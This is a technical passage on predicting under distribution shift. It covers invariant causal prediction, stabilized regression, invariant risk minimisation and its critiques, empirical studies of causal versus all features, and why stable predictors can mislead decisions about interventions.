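The intersection can be empty for different reasons. One is that the outcome has the same distribution in every environment. The empty set then passes, so the intersection is empty whatever other sets pass. This always happens with a single environment.

It can also happen that two accepted sets have nothing in common. Suppose that the average risk $a$ in every training hospital is exactly twice the calibration error $c$. The best prediction from the bad test alone is

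$$\tfrac{2}{3}X_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(a - 2c),$$

and the part that should differ between hospitals cancels. Both $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_2\}$ then pass. An exact cancellation is unlikely, but with two hospitals and small samples an approximate one is enough.

Finally, the test may reject every set, including the true parents. This happens in the example with the hidden habit, where no set is invariant, and it can happen if a new strain changes how the disease develops or if the regression has the wrong form. An analyst should report this case separately, since it is evidence against the assumptions, whereas many conflicting accepted sets only mean that the environments were too alike. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues made no prediction unless at least one set fitted reasonably well. (There is a worse possibility, in which the true parents fail the test and some other set passes. They show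 that, under some assumptions, the output then still contains only direct or indirect causes of the outcome, with high probability.)

### Choosing a predictor from the accepted sets

The intersection of the accepted sets is a poor choice of features for a forecast, and it may not be stable. In the example with the cancellation it is empty, and a forecast without features would be wrong wherever the disease is more or less common than average. A forecaster should instead use the most accurate accepted set, which in the bottom row of the table is the risk factor together with the reliable test. The features in that set can't all be interpreted as causes of the disease, because the test result is an effect of it.

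With limited data, several sets of features may look about equally stable and accurate, so picking just one is risky. Pfister and colleagues therefore average over them, in a procedure called stabilized regression. It fits a regression on every subset of features and computes two scores for each. The stability score is the p-value of a test for invariance, and the prediction score is the negative mean squared error. The procedure drops the sets whose stability score is below a cut-off. It then finds the most accurate remaining set and resamples the data to estimate how much that set's prediction score varies by chance. It also drops sets with clearly worse prediction scores than this one, and averages the predictions of the rest with equal weight.

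If $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$ are both kept in the hospital model, the average prediction is $0.75X_1 + 0.25X_3$, with a mean squared error of 0.625. With more data, only $\{X_1, X_3\}$ remains, and the error falls to 0.5.

Pfister and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random linear models with ten features, where the shifts in the test environments were up to ten times as large as in training. In 542 of the models, no unstable feature was useful, and most methods did about equally well. In the other 458, only stabilized regression and a form of instrumental-variable regression (which here solves the same constrained problem directly) predicted well under the larger shifts, and stabilized regression had the lower error. Both stabilized regression and invariant causal prediction search over subsets of features. An exhaustive search becomes infeasible beyond about 15 features, so one has to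 screen out weak features first and then sample subsets at random.

Running the procedure with and without the stability requirement also shows which features are predictive but unstable. Pfister and colleagues did this with protein measurements from mice on low-fat and high-fat diets. They separated genes whose relation to cholesterol production is the same on both diets from genes whose relation changes. Such comparisons help generate hypotheses, even when forecasting isn't the goal.

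### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching over subsets makes sense only if the features are meaningful variables. In a photograph they are pixels, and no subset of pixels is "the animal". Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed to learn the features and the predictor together. They look for a representation $\Phi$, meaning a function that turns the raw input into new features, such that one and the same predictor $w$ on top of it is the best possible in every training environment:

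$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

If the representation included a background that appears with cows more often in one country than in another, the best $w$ would differ between the two countries, which the constraint rules out.

This problem is too hard to solve directly, because each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version lets $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself, multiplies it by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and adds a penalty if some other multiplier would do better in any environment:

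$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right].$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training by empirical risk minimisation, which minimises average error on the pooled data. Larger values of $\lambda$ give up accuracy for invariance.

Their best-known experiment uses images of handwritten digits. The task is to classify each digit as below 5 or not. Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which limits accuracy from shape alone to 75%. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a model that relied mainly on colour, with 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation reached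 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. That test result was about 6 percentage points below the 73.0% reached by a model that saw only greyscale images, even though the method was not given the information that colour was unreliable.

Critics soon found that this success does not generalise. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while $d_e$ others have relations that vary. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor only if the number of training environments exceeds $d_e$. Otherwise some combination of unstable features looks stable in training, and the method selects it because it carries extra information. Suppose that two badly calibrated tests are off by $+1$ and $-1$ at one hospital and by $+2$ and $-2$ at another. Their average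 is correct at both, so it looks stable in the data from these two hospitals. At a third hospital, where the tests are off by $+3$ and $+1$, the average is off by 2.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses the unstable features except on inputs close to the training environments. In high dimensions, its penalty is so small that distinguishing it from the true invariant predictor would take exponentially many samples. Far from the training data, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and if the correlations reverse there, it can be wrong on more than 97% of cases. The method therefore protects mainly where the new environment resembles the old ones, and ordinary training already works there.

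Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem with the practical version that remains even with infinitely many environments. The penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, which is a much weaker condition than invariance. One can see this in the hospital model. For the predictor $(X_1 + X_2 + X_3)/3$, the derivative in the penalty is

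$$\tfrac{2}{9}\,c\,(3a + c),$$

which is zero if $c = 0$ but also if $c = -3a$. Take one training hospital with $a = c = 0$ and another with $a = 0.2$ and $c = -0.6$. The penalty is zero at both, and the average error is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the stable pair. The objective therefore ranks this predictor above the stable pair however large $\lambda$ is, although its error at a hospital with $c = 3$ would be 1.33.

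Kamath and colleagues worked with a two-bit version of the coloured digits, in which one bit stands for the shape and the other for the colour. With the original noise levels the practical version finds the right answer. They then let the shape disagree with the label 10% of the time, and the colour 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments. The losses, which are half the mean squared error for labels of $\pm 1$, were:

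| Method | Colour wrong 20% (training) | Colour wrong 25% (training) | Colour wrong 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact method performs slightly worse in training, with no loss on the test. The version people can run in practice performs worse than a method that doesn't attempt invariance at all.

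*Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) extends the idea to data without labels, and several papers from 2026, including Xiang's work on hidden variables and loops, develop the theory of invariant sets. But the objections above hold even with unlimited data. The original result has also proved hard to reproduce. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) reran the coloured-digits experiment. Invariant risk minimisation scored 15.2% on the reversed colours, below the 28.3% of ordinary training and over 50 points below the original result. Their greyscale model was also weaker than the original one (64.5% against 73.0%), so part of the drop from the original result probably comes from how they trained their networks. Still, such a large difference between two runs of nominally the same method on the same task is a good reason to check the method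 before relying on it.

### Which kind of invariance to ask for

"Invariant" has several conflicting meanings in this literature. A method may require any one of three distributions to be the same in every environment: that of the representation $\Phi(X)$, that of the representation given the outcome, or that of the outcome given the representation. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, find that the right requirement depends on the causal structure behind the data.

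They start from nuisance factors that affect the input but not the outcome, such as the lighting when a nurse photographs a patient's retina. The goal is a representation that would have come out the same if the lighting had been different. They assume that some hidden common cause links the nuisance factors to the outcome, and that only the distribution of this common cause changes between environments. For example, staff might leave the light on more often for patients who see badly, and clinics might differ in how many such patients they have. Wang and Veitch prove that only three families of causal graph fit this description. The part of the input that the nuisance factors do not affect satisfies a different condition in each:

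- If the outcome causes the input, as eye disease causes damage that is visible in a photograph, this part has the same distribution given the outcome everywhere.
- If the input mixes causes and effects of the outcome, as a large set of medical tests does, and patient demographics confound them, this part consists of the causal parents. The outcome then has the same distribution given this part everywhere.
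- If the input affects the outcome and the hidden common cause affects both the outcome and the nuisance factors, this part has the same distribution everywhere. Their example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people write upbeat reviews and are also quicker to call a review helpful, to a degree that differs between books and electronics.

Enforcing the wrong condition can make predictions much worse. Suppose that $a$ and $c$ both vary in the hospital model and average zero over the training hospitals, and that we consider only linear combinations of the features. A method that requires the same distribution in every hospital would keep only the difference $X_3 - X_1$, because the average risk cancels out of it. This also removes the information about how ill a hospital's patients are on average, and the mean squared error is $1.5 + a^2$. A method that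 requires the same distribution given the outcome would keep only $X_3$, with an error of $2/3 + a^2/9$. Only the requirement that the outcome has the same distribution given the features leads to the stable pair and its constant error of 0.5.

So a forecaster without a graph still needs some causal knowledge to choose a method, though much less than a full graph contains. Often it is enough to know whether the outcome causes the input or the other way round.

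### Larger shifts and ordinary training

The special methods are fragile, but Zheng and Teng argue that varied training data can make them unnecessary, and that larger shifts between training environments bring ordinary training closer to invariant prediction. In the coloured-digits task, they changed the second training environment so that the colour matched the label 50% of the time rather than 80%. The accuracy of ordinary training on the reversed colours rose from 28.3% to 49.5%, while its accuracy in the first training environment fell from 83.6% to 76.3%, as one would expect if it relied less on colour. Invariant risk minimisation improved even more on the reversed colours, from 15.2% to 57.4%.

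The result is plausible and agrees with the earlier finding that least squares puts less weight on a test whose calibration varies widely, but the explanation needs correcting. Ordinary training uses only the pooled data. If the colour is right 90% of the time in one half of the data and 50% in the other, the pooled data are the same as those from a single environment in which it is right 70% of the time. Since the shape is right 75% of the time, colour is the weaker clue, and ordinary training would behave the same way with no shift at all. In the original task, the colour was right 85% of the time on average, so it was the stronger clue. Ordinary training does better when the unstable feature is unreliable on average, which large shifts often cause, but not always.

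Zheng and Teng also give a theorem, but it does not establish their claim. It assumes that the differences between environments stay below some limit, and its error bound improves as that limit rises. Identical environments satisfy this assumption for any limit, so the bound cannot measure the benefit of actual shifts. The evidence for their claim therefore comes from their experiments, which all use synthetic data.

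### How failure shows

Low statistical power has opposite consequences for naming causes and for choosing a predictor. Suppose that there are two training hospitals with 50 patients each, and that their calibration errors are $-0.25$ and $+0.25$. In a regression on all three features, the average residuals of the two hospitals differ by about 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.12. A test of this difference at the 5% level would detect it only about 28% of the time. (With 200 patients per hospital, it would do so nearly 80% of the time.)

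This is harmless for invariant causal prediction, because accepting one more set cannot add a false cause. But a forecaster who uses the most accurate accepted set will usually choose the unstable one, whose error at a new hospital with $c = 3$ would be about 1.26 instead of 0.5. The two uses therefore need different cut-offs. Someone looking for causes should reject a set only on strong evidence, because the guarantee depends on the test not rejecting the set of true parents. Someone building a predictor should require a high p-value before trusting a set, even though this will sometimes exclude a stable one.

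Repeating the search with one environment left out at a time is a simple way to detect weak evidence. If the chosen features change when one hospital is left out, the evidence against some feature depends entirely on that hospital. A long list of accepted sets is another sign of weak evidence, and new experiments can be designed to shorten it.

None of these checks can detect a change that has not happened yet. If every training hospital bought its machines from the same careful manufacturer, then $c = 0$, all three features pass every test, and the error is 0.33 as long as $c$ stays at 0. At a new hospital with $c = 3$, the error rises to 1.33. That hospital could notice the problem before it knows any outcomes, because its patients' two test readings would differ by 3 on average instead of 0.

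However, if both tests read too high by the same amount, the readings would look the same as if a new strain had made the disease worse at every level of the risk factor. The forecaster should rely on the risk factor in the first case and on the tests in the second, but can tell the cases apart only with data from patients whose true disease scores are known.

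## Do causal features predict better in new settings? The evidence

In the hospital model, we know which features to avoid. People working with real datasets usually don't, and a common recommendation is to keep only the features known to cause the outcome, as a precaution. Tests on real data have provided evidence against this recommendation, but they don't show how well it would work under larger changes than those datasets contain.

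Earlier benchmarks suggested that ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, is hard to beat. Nastl and Hardt (2024) recount in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods for out-of-distribution generalisation on image datasets in 2020, and none systematically beat empirical risk minimisation. Gardner and colleagues found much the same for tabular data in 2023. Both benchmarks compared training methods, whereas Nastl and Hardt asked whether a model does better in a new environment if its only features are causes of the outcome.

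### Sixteen prediction tasks

They assembled 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has a natural split between training and test environments. For example, the models that predict income train on most regions of the United States and face New England as the test, and those that predict unemployment face people without a high-school diploma. Nastl and Hardt then sorted the features, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner:

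- A *causal* feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
- The *arguably causal* group contains all the causal features, plus those that plausibly affect the outcome even if the outcome may also affect them.
- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue. Only five of the tasks have any.

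For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 or 23 kinds of model, depending on how many training environments the task had, and tried 50 settings of each. The models included boosted decision trees, neural networks, methods designed for robustness, and five causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models. Nastl and Hardt chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, as a forecaster would have to do without outcomes from the new environment.

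Models that used all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. In all 16, models that used the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those that used only the strictly causal ones. Both results hold "up to error bars", so in some tasks the difference was too small to rule out chance. In seven tasks, the causal features carried so little information that models using them mostly predicted the more common answer for everyone.

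The drop in accuracy in a new environment was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone in seven tasks. It was smaller with causal features in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model achieved this by predicting the majority outcome.

### The diabetes task

The diabetes task uses about 1.4 million responses to an American health survey. The models learn from white respondents, and the test is on respondents of other races. There are 25 features:

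| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education, having ever smoked 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Also arguably causal (13) | Income, two measures of body mass, current smoking, fruit, vegetables, two measures of drinking, exercise, physical health, mental health, time since last check-up, being unable to afford a doctor |
| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, a recent cholesterol test, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
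| Other (2) | State, year of the survey |

Nastl and Hardt's plots for this task show accuracy of about 87–88% for white respondents and about 82–84% for the others, whichever features the model used. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.66% and 83.22%, respectively, for a tuned neural network on the same task.

Using all features improves accuracy here by about a percentage point at most. The drop in accuracy between the two populations also has little to do with the choice of features. A model that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone loses 4.7 points, because diabetes is more common in the second population, while the neural network loses 4.4. Accuracy is a crude measure when the same prediction is right for more than four people in five, so Nastl and Hardt repeated their comparison with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and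 without the outcome. They reached the same conclusions.

The strictly causal group leaves out obesity because diabetes treatment can cause weight gain. The 25 features also don't include age, a major risk factor. High blood pressure, heart disease and strokes all become more common with age, so they may improve the forecast partly because they indicate how old someone is.

### Effects of the outcome, and methods that look for causes

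In the five tasks with anti-causal features, those features alone predicted no better than a constant guess in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. The hospital model would lead us to expect this improvement, which Nastl and Hardt call astounding, because the reliable test in that model is unstable by itself but stable together with the risk factor.

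The special causal methods need several training environments, which eight of the tasks provide. On all eight, they failed to beat standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Their accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of standard models trained on the arguably causal ones. Nastl and Hardt leave open whether the methods had found something like the causes or merely predicted poorly.

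Algorithms for identifying causes from data mostly returned none. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where it could run, and the PC algorithm, a classic method based on independence tests, did so in four of 14. Some results reversed cause and effect. The PC algorithm listed high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, and the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

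Since any sorting by hand will contain mistakes, Nastl and Hardt also removed causal features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set in the new environment in only one task, ASSISTments, which involves predicting whether a student will solve an online problem at the first attempt. All the better subsets left out the skill that the problem tests, such as rounding, even though it is about as clear a cause of success as any feature in the study. The distribution of skills differs a great deal between the training and test schools, so models that used this feature may have had to rely on values they had seldom seen.

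(The sorting in this task does look doubtful in places. The causal group includes the number of attempts a student made, but a student who succeeds the first time has no reason to try again, so this number is at least partly an effect of the outcome.)

### Whether the study tested the theory

Machlanski and colleagues object that many of the features labelled causal did not behave like causes. They cite an appendix in which Nastl and Hardt measured concept shift, a change in the relation between features and outcome, one feature at a time. Machlanski and colleagues looked at three of the tasks where using all features had the largest advantage over using only the causal ones. Some features labelled causal had large shifts, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with vision and cognition in the public health insurance task. Many of the non-causal features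 shifted very little. If Machlanski and colleagues are right, the full set predicted better because it contained more stable information, and either the labels were wrong or hidden confounders disturbed the relations.

They add a simulation in which the ranking reverses. The outcome is

$$y = a x + s\, b^{\top} r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ are the non-causal ones, and $s$ is 1 in training. If $s$ stays at 1, the model with all features wins. If $s$ becomes $-1$, so that the non-causal relation flips, the model with $x$ alone wins.

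Dropping a non-causal feature can reduce error even if its relation to the outcome only weakens and does not reverse. Suppose there is one such feature, independent of $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise also has variance 1. The mean squared error is $1 + (1-s)^2 b^2$ with both features and $1 + s^2 b^2$ with $x$ alone. The two are equal at $s = 1/2$, so dropping the feature lowers the error once its relation to the outcome has lost more than half of its strength. This result follows from the formula and does not show how often real relations weaken that much.

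The evidence from single features is also harder to interpret than Machlanski and colleagues allow. Suppose two risk factors have additive effects on a disease, and the second is more common among patients at a new hospital. Those patients will be sicker at every level of the first factor, so its relation to the disease has shifted, even though it is a true cause and the joint relation of both factors to the disease is unchanged. A large shift in one feature's relation to the outcome therefore need not mean a wrong label or a hidden confounder.

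Both sides accept the theory. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings do not contradict it, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind. The guarantee requires the complete set of parents, and a list of four causes of diabetes that omits age and obesity is far from complete.

They disagree about what to conclude from this. Machlanski and colleagues consider it a weakness that nobody checked whether the causal features were stable before using them. But checking this in the new environment requires outcomes from there, which a forecaster does not have when training the model. Checking across training environments was possible in some tasks, but invariant causal prediction, the method tried, seldom produced any features to use. The study is therefore good evidence against asking experts for the causes and discarding everything else, though not against the theorem about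 a complete set of parents. The reply does not make that procedure any more usable.

Nastl and Hardt suggest that models using all features might predict better than those using only causal features because, if environments are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This holds if the weights depend only on the features, since the chance of the outcome for a given combination of features is then the same in every environment. It can fail if the weights also depend on the outcome, as it does for the COVID-19 model trained when the disease was common.

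### Missing causes and their stand-ins

Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden confounders that differ between environments. A feature that carries information about such a confounder can improve predictions, even if the feature has no effect on the outcome.

The earlier example of the hidden habit $H$, which raises both the risk factor and the disease, shows how. Suppose that the average of $H$ is 0 in training and $h$ at a new hospital. The regression on the risk factor alone then has a mean squared error of $1.5 + h^2/4$ at the new hospital. Now add a questionnaire answer $P := H + N_P$, where the noise has variance 1. It does not affect the disease at all. The best prediction in training becomes

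$$X_1 + \frac{X_1 + P}{3}, \qquad \text{with error } \frac{4}{3} + \frac{h^2}{9}$$

at the new hospital. The questionnaire reduces the ordinary error a little and the damage from the shift by more than half.

Some of Nastl and Hardt's other results fit this account. Accuracy in the new environment fell when they individually removed certain non-causal features, such as marital status and employer-provided insurance in the income task, and the hospital in a sepsis task. They suggest that these features reflect a person's social and economic circumstances, or the kind of patients a hospital serves.

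Reddy and colleagues reran eight of the tasks with five methods. Besides ordinary boosted trees and a neural network, they used invariant risk minimisation, a method that minimises the error of the worst-off training group (group DRO), and one that penalises differences in error between training environments (VREx). These are the average accuracies in the new environments, in per cent:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
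|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| VREx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Ordinary boosted trees are the most accurate method with every group of features. Their accuracy rises by 6.8 points when they use the arguably causal features instead of only the strictly causal ones, and by only another 0.3 when they use all features. For three of the five methods, that last step slightly lowers accuracy. These runs used random settings rather than tuned ones, so small differences mean little. Most of the lost accuracy seems to come from leaving out plausible causes. The case for adding features that nobody thinks are causes is much weaker than the headline result suggests.

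Hidden confounding is a plausible explanation, but the direct evidence for it in these datasets is poor. Reddy and colleagues infer it from several kinds of distribution shift occurring together, and they asked a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest possible confounders. They also estimate how much information the environment carries about the outcome once the features are known. In seven of the eight tasks, the estimate lies between 1.88 and 2.13. These estimates cannot be right, because the outcomes are binary and a binary variable contains at most one bit of information.

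Their main theorem has a problem too. It states that, under hidden confounding, the information in a prediction depends only on how informative the features are within each environment, less whatever the prediction fails to use. Write $\phi$ for the features that the model has learned, $E$ for the environment and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If the features cause the outcome, the proof requires that

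$$I(\phi; E \mid Y) \ge I(\phi; E) \quad \text{and} \quad I(Y; E \mid \phi) \le I(Y; E).$$

But the chain rule for information implies that

$$I(\phi; E \mid Y) - I(\phi; E) = I(Y; E \mid \phi) - I(Y; E).$$

The left side would have to be at least zero and the right side at most zero, so both inequalities hold only when both differences are zero. The same is true in the proof for the other causal direction. The theorem therefore covers only a special case, and examples like the questionnaire are a better argument for stand-ins. In a simulation of that kind by Reddy and colleagues, adding more stand-ins for a hidden confounder steadily lowers the error.

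### A few labelled cases from the new setting

All of this assumes that the forecaster knows no outcomes from the new environment, but forecasters can often collect a few. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) shows when causal knowledge helps in that case.

In one example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. The new population has a different range of skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears. Nobody knows whether the other symptom changes as well. The model could therefore use either the causes alone or the causes with the second symptom. Including the symptom gives better predictions, but it is safe only if that symptom does not change.

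They quantify this with a linear model in which the second symptom is in fact stable, while the causes and the first symptom shift by $t$. The errors are the same as in the hospital model, with $t$ replacing the calibration error. The full set is therefore again best for small shifts, and the set with the stable symptom is best for larger ones.

Labelled cases from the new population can settle which candidate to use, provided that the candidates differ enough. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in error between the best candidate and the next one, $M$ the number of candidates, and $n$ the number of labelled cases. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear regression that a suitable procedure matches the best candidate if, up to a constant,

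$$\Delta \gtrsim \frac{\log M}{n}.$$

The number of candidates matters little because only its logarithm appears in the theorem. The theorem also requires plenty of data from the old environment, a minimum number of labelled cases that grows with the number of features, and a best candidate that is close to the best linear predictor for the new environment.

The procedure splits the labelled cases in half. It fits a fresh model to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If no candidate is left, it returns the fresh model, which protects against relying on old data that no longer apply. Otherwise, it uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates into one predictor, discards those too far from the combination, and repeats both steps until it discards no more.

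A matching negative result is that with two candidates and fewer than about $1/\Delta$ labelled cases, no procedure can reliably avoid an extra error of order $\Delta$. But candidates that are hard to tell apart have similar errors, so choosing the wrong one adds little error.

In the hospital model, suppose someone chooses between the stable pair and the full set by comparing their squared errors on labelled patients from the new hospital. If the machine there is off by 3, the gap in squared error is 0.83, and about ten patients are enough to pick the better predictor nearly every time. If it is off by 1.5, the gap is only 0.08, and the same reliability takes nearly 400 patients. Causal knowledge is most useful between these extremes, where it leaves fewer candidates to compare on the new data. In the simulations by Kostin and colleagues, four labelled cases were too few at medium shifts,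 and the procedure did worse the more candidates it started with. At large shifts, it found the right set even when it started from every possible subset.

Kostin and colleagues also ran the procedure on two real systems. The first is a light tunnel, a laboratory device with sensors, whose parts researchers can deliberately alter. The team trained on three of its environments, kept the sets of features that were invariant across them, and tested on an intervention that was not in the training data. The second is a dataset of gene activity in single cells, where the task was to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others. They present the results as support for the theory. But no set of features in the gene data passed the invariance test, so they had to start from all 512 subsets of the nine genes. Any benefit in the gene data came from the labelled cases and the selection procedure,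 because the procedure used no causal knowledge there.

### What to check before dropping a feature

Dropping a non-causal feature improves prediction in a new setting only if the feature's relation to the outcome changes a lot. Nastl and Hardt ran simulations in which they shifted the features, the outcome or the confounders by up to 10 units. Using all features gave the best predictions unless the shift was large and affected only the anti-causal features. It is therefore normally better to keep the feature when we know how far the training environments differ and have no reason to expect a new one to lie well outside that range.

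A practical way to test whether a feature's relation to the outcome changes between environments is to leave out one training environment at a time, fit the model with and without that feature, and compare the errors on the environment left out. The comparison should include a constant prediction, since a model that has learned nothing can also appear stable across environments.

If the relation between a feature and the outcome changes, it may be possible to fix the problem by redefining the feature. Nastl and Hardt describe how Nestor and colleagues trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy fell sharply when the hospital changed its information system in 2008. It fell much less when they first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same quantity became one feature.

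**Measurement noise.** Machlanski and colleagues point out that a noisy record of a cause may be a poor predictor. It may also be an unstable predictor. Suppose the hospitals record the risk factor with an error of variance 1. A model trained where the average risk is 0 then has a mean squared error of $1.5 + a^2/4$ at a hospital with average risk $a$, even though the risk factor is the only cause. Adding the reliable test lowers this to $0.6 + a^2/25$. When the cause is badly measured, the test result, which is an effect of the disease, provides most of the stability as well as most of the accuracy.

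Before discarding the non-causal features, one should list the known causes of the outcome and check which are missing from the data. If an important one is missing, as age is in the diabetes task, the best remedy is to record it. If that isn't possible, features that stand in for it are worth keeping as long as their link to the missing cause holds. If answers to the questionnaire about the hidden habit shifted by $k$ at a new hospital with no change in the habit itself, the error would rise by $k^2/9$.

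## Deciding whether to act: where a stable predictor gives the wrong answer

A forecast that stays accurate in every hospital is a sound basis for decisions that only prepare people for an outcome, but a bad one for decisions that change the outcome.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people making decisions about rain. One faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, so they need to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. They only need to know how likely rain is, because taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

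Write $A$ for the action and $\pi(A, Y)$ for the payoff, which depends on both the action and the outcome. The gain from doing a little more of $A$ is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dA} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial A}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A}}_{\text{causation}}.$$

The first term is the value of the action with the outcome held fixed. It depends on $Y$, so estimating it requires a forecast. The second term contains the effect of the action on the outcome. Many decisions involve both a forecast and a causal effect, but for the umbrella, $\partial Y / \partial A = 0$, so only the forecast matters. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set the first term to zero, so only the causal effect matters.

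Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They studied 98,090 patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, who had the operation in 2010. Of these, 4.2% died between one and twelve months later. They fitted a model to two thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and then used it to rank the rest by risk. Of the 1% with the highest predicted risk, 43.5% died in that period. (This figure is from their table. The figure in their text is 56%, which doesn't fit their statement that these patients account for a tenth of all futile operations.) They estimate that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10% to eligible people at typical risk would avert about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would also postpone surgery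 for about 38,500 people who would have lived.

It takes causal knowledge to see that this is a pure umbrella problem. Setting $\partial Y / \partial A$ to zero means assuming that the operation doesn't affect whether the patient survives the year. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore left out deaths in the first month, which complications of the surgery may have caused. For the forecast to be the only missing piece, they also had to know what the operation does for people who live, and to check that the riskiest patients were not the ones with the most to gain. Measures of need, such as physiotherapy and visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

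The economist Jacob Marschak drew a finer line in 1953, with the example of a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. To put numbers on it, let the firm sell $q$ units at a price of $10 - q$, with a tax of 2 per unit and no other costs. Its profit is

$$q(10 - q) - 2q = 8q - q^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 4$. A firm that has tried various outputs, for reasons unrelated to swings in demand, can find this maximum by fitting a curve to its own records. It doesn't need to know the demand curve. But if the tax is about to rise to 4 for the first time, the best output falls to 3, and the old curve of profit against output no longer shows this. The firm has to separate the part of the curve that comes from its customers from the part that comes from the tax, and assume that a new tax leaves the customers' part alone. So a decision needs structural knowledge to the extent that it involves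 changes absent from the record.

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, lists forecasting the effects of untried policies among the problems that twentieth-century econometrics clarified, and credits early work by the Cowles Commission, Marschak's research group. Marschak's colleague Tjalling Koopmans had warned in 1949 that although a stable relation in the data probably reflects some persistent structure, and could be derived from it, nobody can derive the structure from the relation alone.

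### Effects of actions in the hospital model

The stable pair in the hospital model predicts the disease score as $(X_1 + X_3)/2$. Suppose that a doctor reads the weights as a guide to treatment. Lowering the risk factor by one unit then seems to lower the disease score by half a point, and lowering the test reading by one unit seems to do the same. According to the equations, the true effects are 1 and 0:

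$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X_1 = x)] = x, \qquad \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{do}(X_3 = x)] = \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The weight on the test is wrong because the test is an effect of the disease. The weight on the true cause is also wrong, because it compares two patients with the same test reading whose risk factors differ by one unit. The patient with the higher risk factor should be a point sicker, but the equal readings are evidence that other influences on this patient's disease were more favourable, which on average cancels half of the difference. When the doctor lowers a patient's risk factor, however, the test reading falls along with the disease.

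If the doctor treats the risk factor and then repeats the test, both features will have fallen by one on average, so the forecast correctly falls by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. But the doctor has to decide whether to treat before the new reading exists. If the doctor instead intervenes on the test, with a drug that only clears the marker from the blood and lowers the reading by $k$, the forecast falls by $k/2$ but the patient is as ill as before.

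Regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the right answer for the risk factor, a coefficient of 1, because nothing in the model causes both the risk factor and the disease, and the regression doesn't hold any effect of the risk factor fixed. Its mean squared error is twice that of the stable pair, but it is more useful for deciding whether to act. No regression gives the right answer for the test, which is zero. Within one hospital, adding the other features reduces the coefficient of $X_3$ from $2/3$ to $1/3$, but never to zero, because the association comes from the direct arrow $Y \rightarrow X_3$, which no third variable can block.

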